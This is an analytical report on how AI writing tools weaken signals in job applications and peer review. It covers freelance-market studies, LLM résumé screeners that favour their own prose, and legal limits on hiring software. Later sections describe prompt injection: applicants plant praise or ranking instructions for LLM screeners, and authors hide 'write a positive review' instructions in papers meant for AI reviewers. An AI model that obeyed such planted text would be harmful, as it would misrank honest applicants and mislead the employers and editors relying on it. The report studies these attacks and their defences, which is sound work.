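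Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal would affect hiring, using a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT. Nobody had measured the freelancers' ability, so they inferred it from the time freelancers chose to spend applying and the prices they asked, assuming that effort is easier for abler people. The correlation between letter score and estimated ability was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, which makes greater effort raise the ability estimate as well as the letter score. A freelancer's reputation, country and speed in finding the job together explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability, so employers had little else by which to judge ability.

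They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. Employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs of taking on a job, perhaps because they had better alternatives, so they were at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Freelancers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. Total surplus, the combined gain to both sides, fell 1%.

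No one has observed this shift toward less able freelancers in the real market. The average winning price fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but by then twice as many people were applying for each job, which could also have lowered prices. The share of jobs that led to a hire was 3% lower than before ChatGPT, and the completion rate was 1% lower. Completion rates are a weak test of ability because LLMs were also helping freelancers write code, which could have hidden a decline in the ability of those hired.

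### The launch of the writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined the months around the tool's launch. Only freelancers with a membership costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, so the researchers could compare those with and without access. They used data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

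Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for freelancers who had previously written generic ones. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (the employer starting a private chat) by 5.2%. An earlier version of the study, by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), reported higher callback rates without qualification. The revised version calls the evidence suggestive, because the gain might disappear if callback rates in the two groups were already diverging.

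The evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal is much stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Callbacks became 70% less sensitive to tailoring in letters written with the tool and 36% less sensitive in letters written without it. Some freelancers who didn't use the tool had probably used ChatGPT instead. Even so, those who still tailored their letters themselves must have lost part of the reward for it, since employers couldn't reliably tell which letters were written with AI.

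Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within the first month. Those who had recently hired on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while the others cut it by just over a quarter. Experienced employers may have noticed sooner that polished letters had become common. Few could have learned this from a series of disappointing hires, because employers rarely hire repeatedly on the site.

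Cui and colleagues still found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Prices and wages also stayed stable.

### How both studies can be right

An AI writing tool can help the applicants who use it while making everyone's cover letters less informative. The first sellers to rewrite their product pages for AI search engines gained similarly.

Stable hiring totals also don't show that employers were choosing equally good people. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, even though the mix of people hired changed a lot. Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they couldn't check whether the mix had changed.

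The two results on wages are harder to reconcile. The simulation removes all the information from letters, while the tool's launch removed about half of their value for predicting callbacks. ChatGPT was already available when Cui and colleagues' data began, so the data probably miss part of the decline. They also end five months after the launch, which may be too soon for freelancers to change their prices. The 5% fall in wages is therefore best read as an estimate of what would happen if the signal disappeared completely and nothing else changed.

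### When AI makes applications more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that whether AI help makes applications less informative depends on whether experts or non-experts gain more from it. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's expertise, effort, luck and, when AI is available, a boost that differs from person to person. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't help the reader tell people apart.

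Suppose expertise, luck and the AI boost all vary by the same amount. Without AI, expertise accounts for half the variation in pitch quality. The table shows what happens when AI becomes available.

| Correlation between expertise and AI boost | Share of variation in pitch quality that expertise predicts |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 56% |

With these numbers, AI makes pitches more informative only if the correlation is above about 0.37. A boost unrelated to expertise still makes them less informative, because it adds variation that the reader can't separate out.

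In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT makes it harder to tell from a written pitch if the writer has real experience. The study had 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Each writer produced pitches for a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Some were applying for jobs in data science or consulting, and others were seeking investment in a new business. Evaluators, who knew when ChatGPT had been available, estimated whether each writer had experience in the field. Their errors were 4% to 9% larger for the ChatGPT pitches, depending on the measure. Non-experts gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, though the difference was marginally significant.

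Evaluators judged writers from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. One possible reason is that experts there know the English terms in their field, which helps them direct the chatbot and spot its mistakes, while non-experts with weak English lack these advantages. Newer models need less direction, so the pattern may have changed since 2023.

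The experiment recruited people from a survey site at about $12 an hour, and nobody was competing for a real job. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, one of the hosts doubted that any of the participants were real experts, and Cowgill agreed that the study was a proof of concept. The theory requires only that some people know more than others, but the 4% to 9% figure may not apply to actual hiring.

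Clearer writing can also help employers without hiding anything. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave randomly chosen job seekers on a freelance site a tool that suggested corrections to their résumés. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, report that the tool reduced errors and made the résumés easier to read. Cui and colleagues add that it improved the job seekers' employment outcomes without making employers less satisfied. Most of the job seekers were not native English speakers, and fixing their mistakes may have made real skills easier to see. The tool could only improve text the applicant had written, whereas an LLM can invent a detailed response to a job post.

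### An experiment with real recruiters

*Labor market signals* (2026), which the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February, reports an experiment from spring 2024. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. About half could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

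ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grades by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a borderline statistically significant result. The weakest letters improved most. Interview chances didn't clearly change, apparently because the letters improved mainly in their openings and closings. Recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. ChatGPT reduced language errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

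This is some evidence that the most useful part of a letter was hard to automate. But the experiment had only 137 students, so it could have missed a fairly large effect on interviews. It also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. An applicant today might be able to give a model a few notes and get back a convincing account of their motivation.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded letters from the first. When asked which ones had involved ChatGPT, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Recruiters who were told which letters had involved ChatGPT didn't mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to good letters written without it, a finding based on just two such letters. If that finding holds more widely, applicants would have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a disclosure rule would depend on their honesty.

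Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used a model to estimate the loss from matching applicants to the wrong firms, and found it was up to 0.8%. Like the 1% loss in the Freelancer.com simulation, this is small for the economy as a whole, but individual applicants could still gain or lose a lot.

### What employers used instead

Reputation is the best-documented substitute for cover letters on Freelancer.com. It comes from years of completed jobs and good reviews, which a freelancer can't produce with one click. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a freelancer's reputation and callbacks grew by 22% after the writing tool's launch, though the link with job offers didn't change. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that employers gave more weight to reputation (first table).

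But reputation doesn't help people who haven't yet had a job on the site. They sent 21% of applications for coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before. A tailored letter had been one of the few ways a capable newcomer could compete with someone who had a long record. Employers also lose if reputation is as poor a guide to ability as the model suggests.

Evidence from Upwork, a competing site, suggests a different pattern. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 and measured how well profiles, education, work history and ratings together predicted who got work. After ChatGPT's release, the importance of this information fell by about 7.8% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to an occupation with no exposure. The importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over time.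 Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so clients care less about whom they hire.

The Upwork result combines reputation with other information and covers nearly two more years, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the growing importance of reputation on Freelancer.com. Clients may first have relied less on letters and more on track records, then come to care less about track records too as AI did more of the work. But this is a guess, because the Upwork data don't include letters and most of the profile information comes from a single snapshot in March 2026.

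There is less evidence of a shift toward price. The 1.1% change on Upwork is small, and neither Freelancer.com study found a clear increase in employers' sensitivity to price. The share of coding jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16% after ChatGPT's release, though some decline was likely anyway because there were twice as many bidders.

Employers can also pay for better information. In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for a costlier check, such as a background investigation, was 6% to 9% higher when writers could use ChatGPT. This shows that the evaluators trusted the pitches less, but it doesn't show how many real employers would pay for such checks.

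Employers could rely on interviews instead of letters, but those on Freelancer.com didn't interview for a larger share of jobs after the tool's launch. Cost may be one reason, since talking to several applicants makes little sense for a $100 job. Software can make interviews cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job after 30 days. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show how much an employer gains by replacing letters with interviews.

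Work samples and trial contracts have the least evidence behind them. Galdin suggests live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a project before committing to the rest, but neither Freelancer.com study measured the results of either approach. In principle, a paid trial should be harder to game than a letter. A freelancer may use an LLM for the trial, but could also use it for the rest of the project, so the employer still sees a sample of the work it would be buying.

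## Job applications: AI screeners and the rules that resist gaming

An employer with 254 applicants can't offer each of them a paid trial, so it first needs a cheaper way to shorten the list. Many employers use software for this, and increasingly the software is an LLM much like the ones that wrote the applications. The LLM may favor applicants who used a particular writing tool, and it may act on text that applicants have planted for it.

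### How software turns a résumé into a rank

An applicant-tracking system is mainly a database of applications that recruiters can search and sort. It copies parts of each résumé into fields such as job title and dates. Many systems also calculate a match score, in the simplest case by counting how many of the advert's keywords appear in the résumé. Automatic rejections usually come from fixed questions the employer has chosen, such as whether the applicant holds a nursing license.

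No study supports the claim, common in career advice, that these systems reject 75% of résumés before anyone sees them. The figure seems to come from the marketing of Preptel, a company that sold résumé help and closed in 2013. The IT professional who heard back after six minutes may have failed a fixed question. But a résumé can go unread without being automatically rejected, because a recruiter who sorts 400 applications by match score may stop after the first 50. Employers rarely say how they configure their systems, so it isn't known how often a score alone ends an application.

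An LLM screener reads résumés as text. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one and print its full prompt in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. The prompt contains a job posting, ten résumés labeled A to J, and instructions to identify the main hiring criteria, compare each résumé with them, and rank all ten without ties, with a short justification for each. Ordinary software then extracts the ranks from the reply. Other screeners score one applicant at a time and sort by score.

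An LLM can recognize relevant experience that a keyword count would miss. But it has no fixed formula for scoring qualifications, so rewording an application can change the applicant's rank.

### Models that favor their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether LLMs favor résumés they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before LLMs were common. For each résumé, nine LLMs each wrote a new version of the short career summary from the rest of the document. Each LLM then compared its own summary with the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger.

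Xu and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how often an LLM picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. After adjusting for writing features such as length and tone, they found gaps of 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Two of the smaller models had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest showed no preference for its own writing.

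LLMs may simply write better summaries, and adjusting for measurable features can't fully rule that out. The researchers therefore had people judge some of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still consistently picked their own summaries when people had preferred the human version. This check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each model.

The results were much less consistent when the competing summary came from another LLM. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points after the adjustment, but GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek-V3's over its own. With human judgments as the standard, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries. Much of the bias against human writing may therefore be a preference for LLM prose in general, which would matter less as more applicants use LLMs.

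Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. An LLM chose four finalists from ten résumés, five with human summaries and five with its own summaries of the same candidates. They report that applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If 60% is a ratio, those applicants got about 2.5 of the four places instead of two. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same wording for a gap between two probabilities, and if that is the meaning here, they got 3.5. The simulation held the candidates' qualifications constant but not the quality of the writing, so some of the advantage may have been deserved.

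The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the LLM to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the gap from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced all three models' gaps to between 23 and 30 points. Much of this reduction would have happened even if the small models had voted at random, which would have halved GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41. The paper doesn't report whether the panel picked better summaries.

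All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. They also received only the two summaries, without the job advert or work history that a real screener would normally have.

### When every applicant uses an LLM

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) gave every applicant an AI-written letter and varied which model wrote it. They paired each of ten real job adverts with 50 real CVs, 25 that matched the advert closely and 25 that matched it moderately on a measure of text similarity. Eleven LLMs each wrote a letter for every candidate. Nine of the eleven also scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. The researchers ran everything four times, producing 414,000 evaluations.

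They compared the scores that the same candidate received with different letters. When evaluators saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 0.45 points above average. Those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, did worst, at 0.53 points below average. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, close matches outscored moderate matches by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

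Even 0.12 points can decide a close case, so Pagan and colleagues counted how often the choice of model to write the letters changed who made a shortlist. Each evaluator first ranked the candidates on CVs alone. The top 25 then got letters written by one model, and the other 25 got letters written by a second model. The evaluator then ranked all 50 again using both CVs and letters.

Even when everyone used the same writer, about 8% of the stronger candidates on average, or two in 25, dropped out of the top 25. In the worst pairing, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, a further 7.3% dropped out, or about 1.8 in 25. Evaluators had the CV for this test, so the 1.8 already reflects the CV's moderating effect. The figure is for a case where every stronger candidate used the worst writer and every weaker one used a good writer, which is unlikely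 in practice. But it is also an average over nine evaluators, and two of them displaced up to 3.2 candidates in 25 for particular pairs of writers.

Adding the CV didn't reduce bias in every evaluator. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased with the CV, making it the most biased of the nine. An employer therefore has to test its screener on the same documents it will use in hiring.

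Evaluators gave the highest scores to letters whose content closely resembled the job advert, and they also rewarded readability. These and other measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as which model had written the letter. So the evaluators were mostly rewarding tailoring, which had stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com by 2024. A screener that judges letters this way gives weight to a signal that applicants can now produce with almost no effort by using AI.

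Pagan and colleagues argue that the bias hurts people who can't pay for AI, because both locally run models did badly. This seems doubtful, since companies offer free versions of much better chatbots. The study included no human-written letters and no human judges, and none of the candidates had chosen to apply for the jobs. Its evaluators included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several cheaper models, but not the strongest models available when the study appeared in November 2026.

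### Planted praise and instructions

Applicants can also address the screener directly. Some hide text by making it white, as website owners did in the 1990s. Baxi and colleagues tested two short additions to a résumé that added no qualifications: a sentence of praise and an instruction to rate the candidate above everyone else.

The experiment used one real job advert, for an IT support specialist, and pools of ten artificial résumés. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years' experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places an applicant who planted text gained on average when nobody else did.

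| Applicant | Screener | Places gained with praise | Places gained with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
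| Five years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The average place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so an applicant among equals can gain at most 4.5 places on average. A gain of 4.2 means that one sentence of praise usually put the applicant at or near the top.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit manipulation on average, though weaker applicants can occasionally overtake stronger ones. This conclusion fits the praise better than the instruction. If DeepSeek-V3.2 normally ranks the five less experienced applicants sixth to tenth, their average place is eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places from there would put one of them above nearly everyone with twice the experience.

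Among equally matched applicants, the gain shrank as more of them planted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% did so. This is the same saturation seen with rewritten product pages, and simple arithmetic explains most of it. Suppose planted text always moves an applicant above everyone without it. In a pool of ten, a single user gains 4.5 places on average, five users gain 2.5 each, and eight gain only one each. Applicants who plant nothing lose more places as the number of users grows, and with eight users the other two lose four each on average.

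An employer shouldn't wait for saturation to solve the problem, since the ranking is most distorted while only a few applicants cheat. Baxi and colleagues suggest having the software extract specific facts, such as years of relevant work, instead of asking it for an overall judgment, and having people check borderline cases. In principle, a sentence of praise has little effect if the employer's formula uses only dates, licenses and job titles. However, an instruction in the application could still make the software extract the wrong facts, and applicants can invent facts.

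The researchers didn't test these defenses. They tried only two models, both well behind those available when the paper came out in June 2026, so the gains may differ in size with current screeners. Real applicants can also write longer or better-targeted text than the two fixed additions.

### When the best rule ignores what applicants write

If better software can't separate good applicants from good writers of applications, an employer might do better to stop reading letters. Qian and Yu work out when that is true. In their model, each applicant has three characteristics:

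- Observable quality is what the employer can see, such as credentials and work history.
- Hidden quality also affects how well the person would do the job, but the employer can't see it.
- Manipulation ability affects only how cheaply the person can exaggerate.

Applicants submit a report about their hidden quality, which could be a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Someone with hidden quality x who submits a report at level r pays nothing if r is no higher than x. Above that level, the cost is

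c((r − x)/θ),

where θ is manipulation ability and c is a function that rises faster and faster. Getting the job is worth 1, so nobody will exaggerate past the point where the cost exceeds 1. As in the basic model of strategic classification, the employer announces its rule first.

Suppose a group of applicants have identical records. Half have a hidden strength and would honestly score 10 on a written task, and the other half would score 0. Let θ be the number of points a person can add before the job is no longer worth it. If θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10, a cutoff of 10 separates the two halves perfectly. Now suppose AI tools help some people far more than others, so that θ is spread from 0 to 100.

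| Range of θ | Cutoff | With hidden strength who pass | Without it who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 0 to 100 | 55 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 10% | 0% |

In the wider range, the two pass rates differ by 10 percentage points at every cutoff from 10 to 100. If θ were spread from 0 to 1,000, they would differ by one point. Improving everyone equally would not shrink the difference. If θ ran from 100 to 110, for example, a cutoff of 110 would separate the halves perfectly again.

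Qian and Yu prove that more sophisticated rules don't avoid the problem. Their proof compares two applicants with the same record. As tools improve, the typical gap between the applicants' hidden qualities stays the same, while the gap between their manipulation abilities keeps growing. This limits how much any rule can favor the applicant with higher hidden quality when hiring chances are averaged over manipulation ability. The limit applies even to rules that vary the chance of a job with the level of the report. As the spread in manipulation ability (θ) grows, the benefit of using reports falls to zero, and the best rule approaches hiring on observable quality alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse".

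Benefit here means the value of the hires minus what applicants spend on exaggerating. An employer that ignores what applicants spend ends up hiring almost the same people, but it has no reason to stop demanding reports. In an extreme case, applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on reports that don't affect who gets hired. Dropping the cover letter would then save them the effort without hurting the employer.

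The result depends on the assumption that, among people with the same record, the ability to manipulate reports is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill in surgery. The assumption is less plausible for jobs that involve using AI all day. Reports can stay informative if better candidates also get more out of AI, as Cowgill and colleagues showed with a model, but they may lose their value even sooner if AI helps weaker applicants most.

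### A second route for people with thin records

Hiring on records alone excludes capable people who haven't yet had a chance to build a strong record. Qian and Yu propose two tracks to address this. Applicants with strong records are accepted directly, without submitting a report. Some applicants just below that level can submit one, but they must meet a very high standard.

The last row of the table shows why this can work. No one without the hidden strength can reach a cutoff of 100, even with the best tools. The few who pass have both the strength and near-maximum manipulation ability.

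Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. Their records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of the people at each level have a hidden strength worth another 40 points to the employer. An employer that hires on records alone takes everyone above 90. Applicants with a record of 90 are worth 110 on average, because half of them have the hidden strength. An applicant with a record of 80 and the hidden strength is worth 120 but is not hired.

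The employer now offers the written route to the 200 people with records between 70 and 90, with θ spread from 0 to 100 and a cutoff of 100. Of the 100 who have the hidden strength, 10 pass, and nobody without it does. The 10 who pass are worth 120 each on average. To make room for them, the employer raises the direct cutoff from 90 to 91 and loses 10 people worth 110.5 each. The total value of its hires rises by 95 points, or 0.8%.

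Even this small gain leaves out the applicants' effort. Each of the 10 had to add 90 points, and the job was worth the effort of adding at most 100, so their effort used up at least 90% of the job's value to them (assuming each point takes the same effort). Qian and Yu subtract this effort when deciding whom to offer the route. They prove that, under further technical conditions, no other rule does noticeably better than two tracks when the spread in θ is large. But the best available gain is small and shrinks in proportion as the spread grows.

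The employer also has to know the highest level that anyone can fake. If a new tool raises that maximum from 100 to 110 and the cutoff stays at 100, about 18 people with the hidden strength pass, along with 9 without it. If there is no maximum to what people can fake, the route gains almost nothing. An employer that can't keep track of what current tools do would have trouble setting the cutoff.

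Two tracks don't help people without credentials much either. In the example, 90 of the 100 people with the hidden strength and a record between 70 and 90 still miss out, because they are worse than the 10 who pass at exaggerating, a skill unrelated to the job. Qian and Yu cite a paper by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) that recommends a fairly cheap extra assessment between application and interview, to give inexperienced applicants another chance.

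### What an extra assessment should test

An assessment helps employers identify able applicants only if AI can't do most of it. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which performance has a routine part, which AI makes easier for everyone, and a creative part, which depends on the person's expertise. While AI is weak, able people put more effort into the creative part and score higher. Once AI is strong enough, everyone concentrates on the routine part, and scores no longer show who is able. The paper concludes that employers should set tasks that depend mainly on judgment, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar problem.

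They tested part of this on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. An LLM counted the creative and routine techniques in each program. More able contestants used about 50% more of the creative techniques but no more of the routine ones, and their models scored about 4% higher. All the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the data support the claim about weak AI but don't test the one about strong AI. Their theoretical model also assumes that AI doesn't help with the creative part, which is much less true of current systems than of earlier ones.

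Employers can instead allow AI and judge how well people use it. Qiu and colleagues report that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates repair a broken program with an AI assistant, while interviewers watch how the candidates direct the assistant and check its answers. In such a test, skill with AI tools is part of what the employer wants, so candidates who use them better deserve higher scores.

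### Real applicants mistaken for fakes

Qian and Yu assume that the employer can see an applicant's record, but employers usually see the applicant's own description of it instead, which software can invent. The more an employer relies on records, the more it needs to verify them, and the more verification errors matter.

Most figures on fake applicants come from surveys by companies with something to sell. In 2025, Gartner, which sells research and advice to employers, surveyed 3,000 job candidates and reported that 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. This doesn't show what share of applications for a given job are fake. Surveys that ask recruiters whether they have encountered fakes are weaker evidence still, because they count suspicions. Recruiters in the Philips and PwC experiment did no better than chance at guessing which letters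 had involved ChatGPT.

There seems to be no reliable count of real applicants whom employers have rejected as fakes, and those applicants rarely learn that this was the reason. The number could easily be large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are fake, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It flags 45 fakes and about 48 real applicants, so more than half of those it flags are real.

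The choice of check also determines which applicants are harmed. A new online profile or a short work history may suggest a fake applicant, but recent graduates and immigrants often have both. Hiring based on records already puts these groups at a disadvantage.

The harm to a real applicant who is flagged depends mostly on how the employer responds. Automatic rejection takes away their chance at the job, while showing identification on a short video call takes a few minutes. Checking only shortlisted applicants would keep the number of calls manageable, but it wouldn't help real applicants whom fakes had already pushed off the shortlist.

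### Legal limits in late 2026

EU data-protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. An employer can't reject someone by software alone except in limited cases, such as when the applicant has explicitly consented. In those cases, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a screening score that recruiters nearly always follow. The EU's AI Act has also banned emotion-recognition software in the workplace since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment.

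Most of the AI Act's duties for hiring software don't apply yet. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* says the Act classifies recruitment and candidate-selection tools as high-risk, and the resulting duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In June, EU governments gave final approval to delaying them until December 2, 2027, ComplexDiscovery reports. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

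In the United States, ordinary discrimination law applies to hiring decisions made by software as well as by people. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that an age-discrimination case over screening tools made by Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, could proceed as a nationwide collective action. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. An Illinois law, in effect since January 1, 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, prohibits uses of AI in employment that result in discrimination against protected groups and requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI.

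California and Colorado have broader rules that take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's apply only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. For human involvement to count as meaningful, the reviewer must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. Colorado's rules also cover software that only assists a decision, if its output matters to the outcome.

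Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that presume an applicant's AI score influenced a recruiter's decision if the recruiter saw the score before deciding (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information and had enough time to do so. The presumption concerns only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. A court order has paused enforcement while xAI, an AI company, challenges the law.

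If the Colorado rules survive, a rejected applicant will be able to request a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without using AI. The review could help a real person whom software had flagged as fake. But the requests could also be automated. A bot that sends a thousand applications at two cents each could request a thousand reviews almost as cheaply, and each would take up a recruiter's time.

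## Scholarly publishing: AI-written papers, AI-written reviews and submission limits

In peer review, a journal editor or conference organizer sends each paper to a few specialists, who report on its quality and advise whether to publish it. Most of these researchers are unpaid, unlike the recruiters who read job applications. Their time is limited, so papers have to wait for review.

The effort of writing used to keep submission queues short. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. The magazine later reopened, saying it could tell human stories from AI ones well enough, though nobody knows how long that will last. According to The Conversation's *AI-generated text is overwhelming institutions*, the same essay also describes large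 amounts of AI text reaching newspapers, courts, lawmakers and academic journals.

### What happens when submissions double

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, and its reviewers can handle 100. If submissions double, the queue grows by 100 papers every month. After a year, 1,200 papers are waiting, and a new one will wait a year. The journal can shorten the queue by using fewer reviewers per paper, hurrying reviewers, or rejecting papers unread, but each leads to more mistakes.

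The extra papers may also be worse. Suppose 25 of the original 100 papers are good, but only 5 of the additional 100. Reviewers correctly judge 80% of both good and weak papers, or 70% of each if they have to hurry.

| Situation | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 papers, careful reviewers | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| 200 papers, careful reviewers | 24 | 34 | 41% |
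| 200 papers, hurried reviewers | 21 | 51 | 29% |

Reviewers' mistakes also encourage more submissions. A weak paper sent to up to five journals in turn has a 67% chance of being accepted if reviewers are careful and an 83% chance if they are hurried.

Reviewers' workload is already heavy. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR says 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of more than four each.

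### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Overloaded reviewers can have an LLM write their reviews, and some authors have tried to exploit this by hiding instructions to LLMs in their papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that another search found 18. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

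The true number was probably higher, because authors could send a doctored version to a conference and post a clean one. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a trap only needs an instruction that exposes the LLM, such as one to review a different paper. The instructions in these papers consistently favored the authors.

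It isn't clear how well the hidden instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user asked the LLM for critical comments, so they may work mainly when reviewers just ask for a review and paste in the output.

On July 11, 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) changed its *Publication Ethics* to treat hidden text meant to win a favorable review as scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer wasn't allowed to use an LLM. The policy compares the practice to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. The organizers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted, but left those papers accepted because the conference was about a week away.

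Publishers still had different rules for reviewers when Lin checked in July 2025. Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use with disclosure. Lin recommends that journals compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, which should expose most hidden instructions. Search engines look for cloaking in much the same way.

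### AI-written reviews at ICLR

The ICLR conference publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. For *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through a classifier made by Pangram, which sells AI-text detection. The classifier sorts text into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It rated 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

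As a control, Pangram ran the same classifier on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. The classifier labeled none of them fully AI-generated, so false positives are unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

However, the classifier can't show whether the reviewer or an LLM judged the paper. A reviewer might have read it carefully and had an LLM turn rough notes into prose. Emi thinks many reviewers also let the LLM judge the paper, because AI-written reviews gave higher scores. Fully AI-generated reviews averaged 4.4 points and fully human ones about 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). But reviewers who use AI may simply be more lenient. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would at least rule out differences between the papers as the cause.

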